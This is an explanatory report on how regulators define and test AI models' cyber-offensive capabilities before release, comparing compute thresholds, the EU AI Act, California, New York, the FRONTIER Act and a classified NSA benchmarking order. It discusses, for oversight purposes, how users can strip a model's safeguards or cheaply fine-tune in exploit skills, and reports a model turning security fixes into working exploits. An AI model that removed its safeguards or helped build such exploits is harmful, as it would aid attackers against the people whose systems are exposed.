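# How regulators define and test the potential cyber-offensive capabilities of AI models before release

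## Where the phrase "potential capabilities" comes from

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, and the more capable ones can turn a flaw into a working attack. Governments and AI developers therefore try to learn how much a new model could help an attacker before it is released to the public. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation, and much of its vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things to a system that its owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Testers often score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. For example, a benchmark might contain fifty programs with known flaws, and the score would be the share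 of flaws the model finds.

The legal question behind a test determines what the test has to show. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies, which rent out computers in data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required these companies to tell the government when a foreign customer rented machines to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in ...". A company would have had 15 calendar days to report. But the finished model would not exist until training ended, perhaps months after the customer signed the contract, and nobody, including the customer, could benchmark it before then.

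Nobody can work out from the plans what a model will be able to do, either. Developers start from a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run huge amounts of text and code through it, adjusting the numbers so that its predictions improve. Nobody writes a skill such as finding software flaws into the weights by hand. When the main run ends, the weights are in effect the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can operate it. (Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight".) The weights can still change through fine-tuning, a further and usually much cheaper round of training on chosen examples that pushes a general model toward a particular job. A developer can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, through software that lets it take a step, read the result and take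 another. A good deal of what a model can eventually do therefore depends on work done after the training run that the cloud company hosted.

### What the draft rule would have required

The draft was based on two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers for theft or espionage and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added the duty to report AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security connected the two orders by arguing that foreign attackers could now rent enough computing power to train models that would assist or automate their attacks.

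Its definition starts from a category in the 2023 order, the "dual-use foundation model", which covers large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security. A model could qualify by having the technical conditions of that category, or by having "technical parameters of concern", a phrase the Bureau left unexplained. Either way it also needed capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of" malicious cyber activity. The Bureau gave seven examples:

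- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access
- vulnerability discovery
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- data poisoning, the corruption of data that another system learns from
- choosing and ranking targets
- producing or spreading disinformation or misinformation
- remote command-and-control, the steering of an attack from a distance

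This is a low bar, because a model that writes a fluent, friendly email can "aid" an "aspect" of social engineering even if it has no technical skill. Disinformation is also an odd item to include, since the draft elsewhere defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as an attempt to compromise or impair computer systems or the information on them, and a false news story need not do either.

A model would meet the definition if it met technical conditions that the Bureau planned to publish later in separate interpretive rules. The only condition the Bureau suggested was the amount of computing power used in training. Because the wording is "if" rather than "only if", a model outside the published conditions might arguably still fall under the broad language about aiding attacks. However, the Bureau also described its future conditions as a binding interpretation of the whole phrase.

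The duty applied to transactions, and a deal would count if it "results or could result in" the training of such a model. In the Bureau's simplest example, a foreign company agrees to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the deal is reportable at signing because the planned specifications meet the technical conditions. In another example, the specifications fall short at signing, but the deal becomes reportable after training begins, when changes in the procedure or "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. This is the only example that mentions an observation about capability, and the observation matters only as evidence of whether the model will meet the technical conditions.

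The duty to report arose when a provider had "knowledge", defined much as in export-control law to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Consciously disregarding known facts or willfully avoiding them would count as evidence of such awareness. The report would have given the customer's identity, payment details and security practices, including any incident in the previous four years that had exposed its models' weights. It would also have given the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and the kind of chip, but none of this information describes what the model can do.

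### A number in place of a definition

In section 4.2(c) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose the reporting rule and told it to determine the technical conditions under which a large model has potential capabilities for malicious cyber use. Until Commerce did so, an interim definition covered any model whose training required more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its maximum would take 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

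A legal trigger of this kind is called a compute threshold. It is convenient because a cloud company can apply it, knowing how many chips it rented out, for how long, and how it connected them. But the formula does not measure anything about hacking. A model trained past the threshold entirely on weather records would have had "potential capabilities" for cyberattack, while a small model built specifically to break into networks would not. Whether training compute tracks cyber skill closely enough to excuse such cases is an empirical question, and the order contained no argument on it. The definition also required a single data center, so a training run split between two sites could fall outside it, however large the run was.

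### Objections from researchers and the cloud industry

The Bureau received 522 submissions on the draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many concerned the definition.

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the Bureau had to settle what both "potential capabilities" and "large" meant before it could monitor anything. They thought the first term was far too broad because, by their reading, it covered any model able to generate computer code, which in 2024 already included most of the latest language models. "Large" had no definition yet, and they recommended a compute threshold as imperfect but probably the best option. A threshold set too low would flag more models than officials could review, while one set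 too high would miss smaller models with worrying abilities. Developers also have strong reasons to reduce the computing they use, and may be able to split a training run across several cloud companies so that none of them sees it exceed the threshold.

Feldgoise and Dohmen's deeper complaint was that the Bureau had clearly explained how the identity checks would address hackers' use of rented servers, but had not said what threat the AI reporting was meant to address. They questioned why the Bureau would monitor the training of models and not their use. A foreign attacker did not need to train a model, they pointed out, and criminals had recently used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in their operations. They suggested that the Bureau might target the threat better by looking for dangerous models already running on rented machines, if that were technically feasible. They also urged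 it to delay the AI reporting until allied countries adopted matching rules, because foreign developers could otherwise rent servers elsewhere.

The point about training is strong, because an attacker who downloads a finished model never appears as a customer training one. The Bureau could have replied that someone has to train the model first, and that recording who does so gives early warning. That would be a reasonable argument for monitoring very large training runs in general, but it has little to do with cyberattacks.

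The cloud industry had a more basic objection to the draft, which was that providers "do not have visibility into their customer's models", as SIIA (2024) put it. SIIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, is a trade body with nearly 400 members, including cloud companies. Providers normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, and customers treat the rest as confidential. BSA (2024), another software trade association, added that contracts and some local laws limit what providers may look at. The words "could result in" therefore alarmed SIIA, since almost any purchase of computing could at some point lead to a customer training a large model. BSA also objected to the criminal penalties, which ran to fines of $1,000,000 and 20 years in prison.

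Both associations had commercial reasons to want a lighter rule. Their claim about visibility is still easy to believe for ordinary rental, where the customer runs its own software on someone else's hardware. It is weaker for two of the Bureau's examples, in which the American company trains the model for the foreign client and would presumably see much of it.

SIIA wanted reports only on transactions that actually result in training a large model that meets technical criteria a provider can observe. It also asked the Bureau to exclude fine-tuning. BSA proposed the 10²⁶ threshold but conceded that it would catch some harmless uses of large amounts of computing power and miss some powerful small models. Under BSA's plan, foreign customers would report themselves to the government, and providers would only check that they had. This would also ease a conflict with the Stored Communications Act.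 Both associations argued that this federal privacy law forbids providers from handing over such customer records without legal process, such as a subpoena.

So the researchers and BSA returned to something very like the stopgap in the executive order. None of the three submissions included a way to predict, at the time of the contract, what the model would be able to do.

### What became of the order and the draft

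President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). This removed the interim definition and the instruction behind the AI reporting duty. The identity checks were based separately on the 2021 order.

Akin Gump had expected a final rule, but none seems to have followed. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, shows no step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Cloud companies never came under the duty because a proposed rule isn't binding.

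The same agency did regulate cloud access to AI chips in November 2026, with an interim rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an export license for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. An exporter can check chip performance and a corporate address without judging what the customer's model might do.

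### Three meanings of "potential"

The 2024 draft said that a transaction "could result in" training a model with "potential" capabilities that "could be used" for harm. The uncertainty about the transaction disappears once the model exists, but the uncertainty in "potential" remains even when testers have the finished weights. In the broadest sense, a potential capability is something a model could do if someone prompted, equipped or modified it well, whether or not it does so as released. That covers at least three situations, which the Bureau did not separate. Suppose a tester asks a model to find a flaw in a web server, and it finds none.

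A model may have a capability it has not yet shown. It may find a flaw it previously missed, with the same weights, if it is given a better prompt, a debugging tool or fifty attempts instead of one. Feldgoise and Dohmen described this problem when they warned that developers often do not understand a model's worrying capabilities until they have done extensive red-teaming, a structured effort to attack the model and uncover its dangers. They added that the capabilities sometimes come to light only after release, when the model has already caused harm. Further testing can confirm such a capability with a single success, but another failure does not rule it out.

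A capability may also be reachable by modifying the model. A model might fail at a task whatever the tester tries, then succeed after a customer fine-tunes it on a few thousand worked exploits. In 2023 the White House covered this possibility by extending the category of dual-use foundation models to any that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous skills. The word "easily" matters because, with enough data and computing, someone could retrain almost any large model to do almost anything. A definition with no limit on effort would cover almost all of them.

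SIIA asked that the rule leave out fine-tuning. It was right that the rule would become enormous if every fine-tuning job counted as a training run. But an exemption would have hidden from the government what may be the cheapest way to turn a harmless model into a harmful one.

The remaining possibility is a capability that is harmful only in the hands of a capable user. If the model finds a flaw and describes it correctly, harm follows only if the person reading the answer can build an exploit, get it to the target and avoid notice. Feldgoise and Dohmen made the related point that the harm a large model causes depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows in advance. The natural measure is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools otherwise available. Uplift can differ sharply between users. A correct description of an obscure flaw may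 save an expert weeks but be useless to a beginner, who may gain a lot from step-by-step help with a well-known attack that may do nothing for the expert.

A developer can look for capabilities its model hasn't yet shown by testing it harder. To judge what others could do with the weights, it has to guess at their budgets and skill. To judge uplift, it needs some knowledge of real attackers and the tools they already have. The cloud company in the 2024 draft had chip counts and billing records, but none of this information.

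## How laws word the definition

Laws on dangerous AI models identify the models they cover by an input to training (usually the number of arithmetic operations), a test result, a harm the model might contribute to, or an official's judgement. Most laws combine these criteria, and the phrase that sounds most like a definition of danger often doesn't determine which models the law covers.

### Executive Order 14110 and performance at dangerous tasks

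President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, came closest to describing a dangerous capability in words. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", strong performance on tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples was a model that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target.

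Read literally, that example covers only models that can both find flaws and exploit them. But the examples follow the words "such as by", so they are not exhaustive. Officials could have argued that finding flaws in thousands of products is a serious risk by itself. The definition sets no scale for "high", "serious" or "powerful", and it includes no test or score.

A model meets the definition even if it reaches users with technical safeguards, such as refusals or filters, meant to stop them from using the unsafe capability.

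Developers of models in this category had to report to the Commerce Department on the models' training, the protection of their weights and the results of red-team tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require this. But this duty, like the one planned for cloud companies, had an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer did not have to report a model below the threshold, even if it clearly met the verbal definition.

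### What "easily modified" leaves open

The phrase "could be easily modified" does not specify who would do the modifying, and the same model may be easy for its developer to modify but practically fixed for the public. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, its engineers can retrain the model however they like, while a customer can only write better prompts, connect the model to tools and perhaps buy a fine-tuning service. Anyone with a copy of the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, can do much of what the engineers can, given enough hardware.

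What counts as modifying is also unclear. The order defines an "AI model" as one component of an information system, and an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. Adding a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, arguably changes the system but not the model. If so, a model that can break into a network only with a good scaffold has not been modified. One could reply that such a model already "exhibits" the skill, because the model determines each step. The two readings differ on whether the definition covers a model that fails when tested without tools.

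Modifying a model can mean removing a restraint or adding a skill. In its *Glossary*, NTIA (the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department) observed that people who have an open model's weights "can remove superficial safeguards that prevent model misuse". They can also give the model more permissions than its developer intended. NTIA was writing about loss of human control, but the point applies equally to hacking. Under the order, however, safeguards were already irrelevant. If "easily modified" covered only removing refusals, it would add little to the sentence on safeguards, so it more naturally covers modifications that make the model better at something.

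How cheap can such a modification be? A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a short piece of text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a set of 5,000 worked exploits, each 2,000 tokens long. One pass through the set takes roughly

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁷ tokens = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, this fine-tuning takes about one eight-millionth as many. Almost any fine-tuning job of this kind needs little computing, but it may not work. Somebody has to write or collect 5,000 correct exploits, check that they run, and notice if the model has merely memorized them. That may take many months for a team of specialists, who are also the people least in need of the model's help.

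Modifying a model can also become much easier after release. Once one skilled group fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result, others only need to download it. A model could therefore become "easily modified" through someone else's work, even if the original weights stay the same and the developer does nothing further.

A more usable clause would specify the attacker, budget, time and access, such as five competent engineers with $100,000, one month and whatever access the release gives them. Testers could at least try to reproduce those conditions. Any such figures would be arbitrary, and a foreign intelligence service could easily exceed them, which is a fair argument for leaving the word vague. The vagueness also did little harm in 2023, because the reporting duty depended on a count of operations. It would matter much more in a law whose duties depended on the verbal definition.

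### The European Union's moving yardstick

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 3 ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve. A model that was among the best at hacking in 2024 may be far behind the leaders in 2026, even if the systems it can break into are no better defended.

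Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission's own decisions, none of them specific to cyberattacks. They include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

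The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and, "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk. Meeting the condition is therefore evidence of capability that the developer can try to rebut.

Hacking is covered at the next stage, through the duties placed on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, makes cyber offence one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The entry covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, whether the model enables people who could not otherwise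 attack or increases the damage that capable attackers can do. Its examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation.

Under the code, signatories set risk tiers according to what a model can do, then judge whether the risk is acceptable with their safeguards in place. Safeguards therefore affect the decision to release a model more than they affect its tier. The code also comes closest to answering "easily for whom?", because under it testers should work as hard to draw out a model's abilities as realistic attackers would.

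Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that means about 1.7 × 10²⁵, nearly three million times the compute of the fine-tuning job described above. This threshold is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for the paperwork after a large retraining job, but it would miss nearly every low-compute modification that makes a model more dangerous.

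### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" solely as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A developer cannot contest the classification of a model above this threshold, and state officials cannot add a model below it because it did well on a cyber test.

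The law defines danger separately, as "catastrophic risk", and this definition governs what developers must assess. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

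That leaves a large gap for cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and write an exploit but runs the attack personally, a human is directing the conduct. The entry on expert help doesn't apply either, because it covers only the four kinds of weapon. The definition also requires a "single incident", and a ransomware gang that robs 500 small firms one at a time may never cause a billion dollars of damage in any one attack.

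All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, in which they choose their own capability thresholds. Their safeguards count as ways of reducing that risk. People outside the companies may eventually do more of the judging. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that California has enacted two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

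New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally passed the legislature with a ban on releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 dropped the ban and brought the act's definitions close to California's, including the 10²⁶ threshold. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

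### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would apply much of California's wording nationally. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, the same two measures of harm and nearly the same list of incidents. The most important change for cyber adds a "cyber weapon" to the entry on weapons. The entry would then cover a human attacker who gets help from a model, if the help "is not publicly available".

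The bill does not define "cyber weapon". An exploit kit that disables power stations presumably is one, but a description of an unpatched flaw may not be. The wording on public availability is also unclear. If a free open-weight model already gives the same help, that help is publicly available in the ordinary sense, so the entry on weapons seems not to apply. But a separate exclusion, for information that people can get elsewhere, counts only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters did not want the availability of one AI model to exempt another.

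Computing that the developer uses for fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold, as in California. A developer must also publish a new report after a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The examples include releasing the weights and offering a new fine-tuning capability. These acts allow other people to modify a model, and a regulator can observe them without estimating how easy the modification would be. This seems better than the 2023 clause, though it applies only to models already over the threshold.

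A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the official could not extend the bill to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. The bill directs the official to choose the level that best separates models presenting catastrophic risk from the rest.

The duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a frontier model would report on new models and safety incidents. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also publish a risk framework, register and undergo yearly audits. For companies above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a licensed outside organization would judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that they reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh it. A model's usefulness to defenders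 could therefore offset its usefulness to attackers.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. According to the summary, the bill would also block new state obligations on the subjects it covers, and is aimed at the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315.

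The bill has not become law. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass this bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

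### Executive Order 14409 and the unwritten definition

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order does not specify a number of operations or list harms.

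The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define its central term. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the order also leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, and that the classified process will apparently determine the meaning. Officials share results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. The firm concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation.

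The order is the only one of these texts that uses measured cyber skill as the criterion, so a harmless weather model would not qualify just because of its size. But the order has no rule on whether the NSA should test a model with its safeguards on or off, or whether it should count what the model could do after fine-tuning. Those choices could easily decide the result, and outsiders may not be able to see them.

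Formally, meeting the definition creates no duty for developers. They may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this limit applies only to that section. Export controls rest on other law, and Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for them.

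The designation marks a model for examination before release, but the White House order also uses it when describing tools for defenders. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

### The texts compared

| Text | What brings a model in | Does modification count? | Do safeguards count? | Who decides? | What follows |
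|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Performance at dangerous tasks; for reports, 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if "easily" done | No | Developer, under Commerce's technical conditions | Reports to Commerce |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capabilities near the frontier, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer's training counts; an outsider's large retraining can create new duties | Mainly when judging whether the risk is acceptable | Developer notifies; Commission can designate | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
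| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer's fine-tuning adds to the total | Only in the risk assessment | Developer counts | Published reports and, for large firms, a risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer counts | Published framework and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Yes; releasing weights can also require a new report | Yes, weighed with benefits against risk | Developer counts; outside verifiers and Commerce judge risk | Reports, audits, possible suspension |
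| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | No rule in the order | No rule in the order | NSA director | Voluntary early access for the government |

### One model, six answers

A hypothetical general-purpose model has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It is excellent at finding vulnerabilities in common software but mediocre at turning them into exploits. Its developer keeps the weights private and uses filters that block most requests resembling an attack.

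The model is probably a dual-use foundation model under Executive Order 14110, regardless of its filters. The developer could argue that it is too weak at exploitation to qualify, since the order's cyber example refers to "discovery and exploitation" together. But the definition also covers models that "could be easily modified" to gain such capabilities, which largely answers the argument if a modest round of fine-tuning would add the missing skill. Even so, the developer would not have had to report the model, because training it took half the operations set as the interim reporting threshold.

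In the EU, the model's training compute is five times the AI Act's threshold, so the Act presumes it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of how well it finds vulnerabilities. The developer might argue that the best models of 2026 are far stronger overall. That argument is harder to make if the model matches them at finding vulnerabilities, because Article 3 does not specify whether a model must match the most advanced models overall or in one dangerous skill. Pointing to the filters would probably not help much either, because a filter running on a separate server is hardly one of the model's own "specific characteristics".

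California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all exclude the model, whatever it can do, because their definitions require "greater than" 10²⁶ operations. It remains excluded even if the same company owns a larger model, since the required framework covers only the company's frontier models. The Commerce Secretary could not use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against it, however alarming the test results were.

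Under Executive Order 14409, whether the NSA director designates a model depends on the classified threshold and on how much finding flaws counts in the benchmark compared with exploiting them. The number of training operations is irrelevant. The developer of a designated model can still decline the voluntary review.

If the developer then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model to hold better conversations, with no effect on its security skills, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model comes under both state laws and the federal bill. If the developer had instead used 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train the original model to write exploits, the model would be more useful to an attacker but would remain outside all three texts.

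Crossing the threshold also does not guarantee that anyone will assess the relevant danger. In California, the larger model's developer would have to publish a report when releasing it and, if the company is big enough, explain how it handles catastrophic risk. But the state's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a criminal who asks the model to find a flaw and then carries out the attack by hand. The federal bill might cover this case, depending on whether a court considers what the model supplied a "cyber weapon".

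## Training compute as a first filter

Regulators count training operations, even though the count says nothing directly about hacking, because they can have the figure so early. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data before it reserves the chips, and the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token then gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

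6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 36% of the American 10²⁶.

A cloud company can use its rental records and the speed of its chips to calculate the most computation a customer could have used, without seeing the customer's plans. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Some 320,000 of these chips would match the cluster described in the 2023 executive order, which could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Even a cluster that large would take 11.6 days to reach the American threshold at full speed, and 29 days at 40% of full speed, so a provider has some time to notice. But chip-hours alone don't show whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one for its own users.

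The cost of training also rises with the number of operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small companies.

### The September 2024 reporting rule

Eight months after its draft rule for cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for American developers. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), anyone in the United States who conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter. So would anyone acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking of over 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau would then have sent questions on the topics listed in the executive order, and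 the company would have had 30 days to answer.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and noted that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was meant for the next generation of models.

It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but was less clear about which operations to add together. Its definition of training included fine-tuning, but the trigger was a single "training run" above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and 5 × 10²⁵ for a later one could have argued that neither run was reportable. California avoids this problem by using a cumulative total.

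METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supported the proposal in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), but asked the Bureau to name the cyber tests in the rule itself. METR pointed out that the Bureau's explanation mentioned tests for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, while the list of required topics referred only to "relevant" red-team testing. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS warned that quarterly notices might miss a sudden breakthrough and recommended that the Bureau be able to request reports between quarters.

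President Trump revoked the underlying executive order four months after the Bureau published the proposal.

### Strong cyber scores below the thresholds

According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These correlations are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Its link to cyber skill could be even weaker, because hacking is only one of the abilities that compute tends to improve.

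Outsiders can't properly do the obvious check, plotting cyber scores against training operations for all the leading models, because companies often keep the counts for their closed models private. Developers of open-weight models tend to publish N and D. Many open-weight models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. An official who mistakenly used the total parameter count would get 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and place GLM-5 above the American threshold, when the correct estimate is below even the European one.

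V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a closer case. It activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and DeepSeek says it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens.

| Model | N (active) | D | 6ND | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% | 36% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 7% |
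| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 94% | 9% |

These models are good at security work. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, *GLM-5* reports scores of 43.2% for its own model, 50.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 39.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-4.7, scored 23.5%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar conclusions about later versions after giving models 70 short security tasks with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 has the same number of active parameters as GLM-5, so its main training would have needed about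 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU compute threshold and 417 trillion to reach the American one.

The gap was wider on a longer test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out.

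The most capable cyber models may well be the ones with the most training compute. But models below the thresholds are only months behind and can still do harm. Reports listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. They also describe how it turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

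### Skill that the count misses

GLM-5.3 is also the clearest case of a model gaining cyber skill outside the main training run. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after the main run, which is called pre-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful behavior more likely. This method is well suited to finding software flaws because a program can check whether an input crashes the target.

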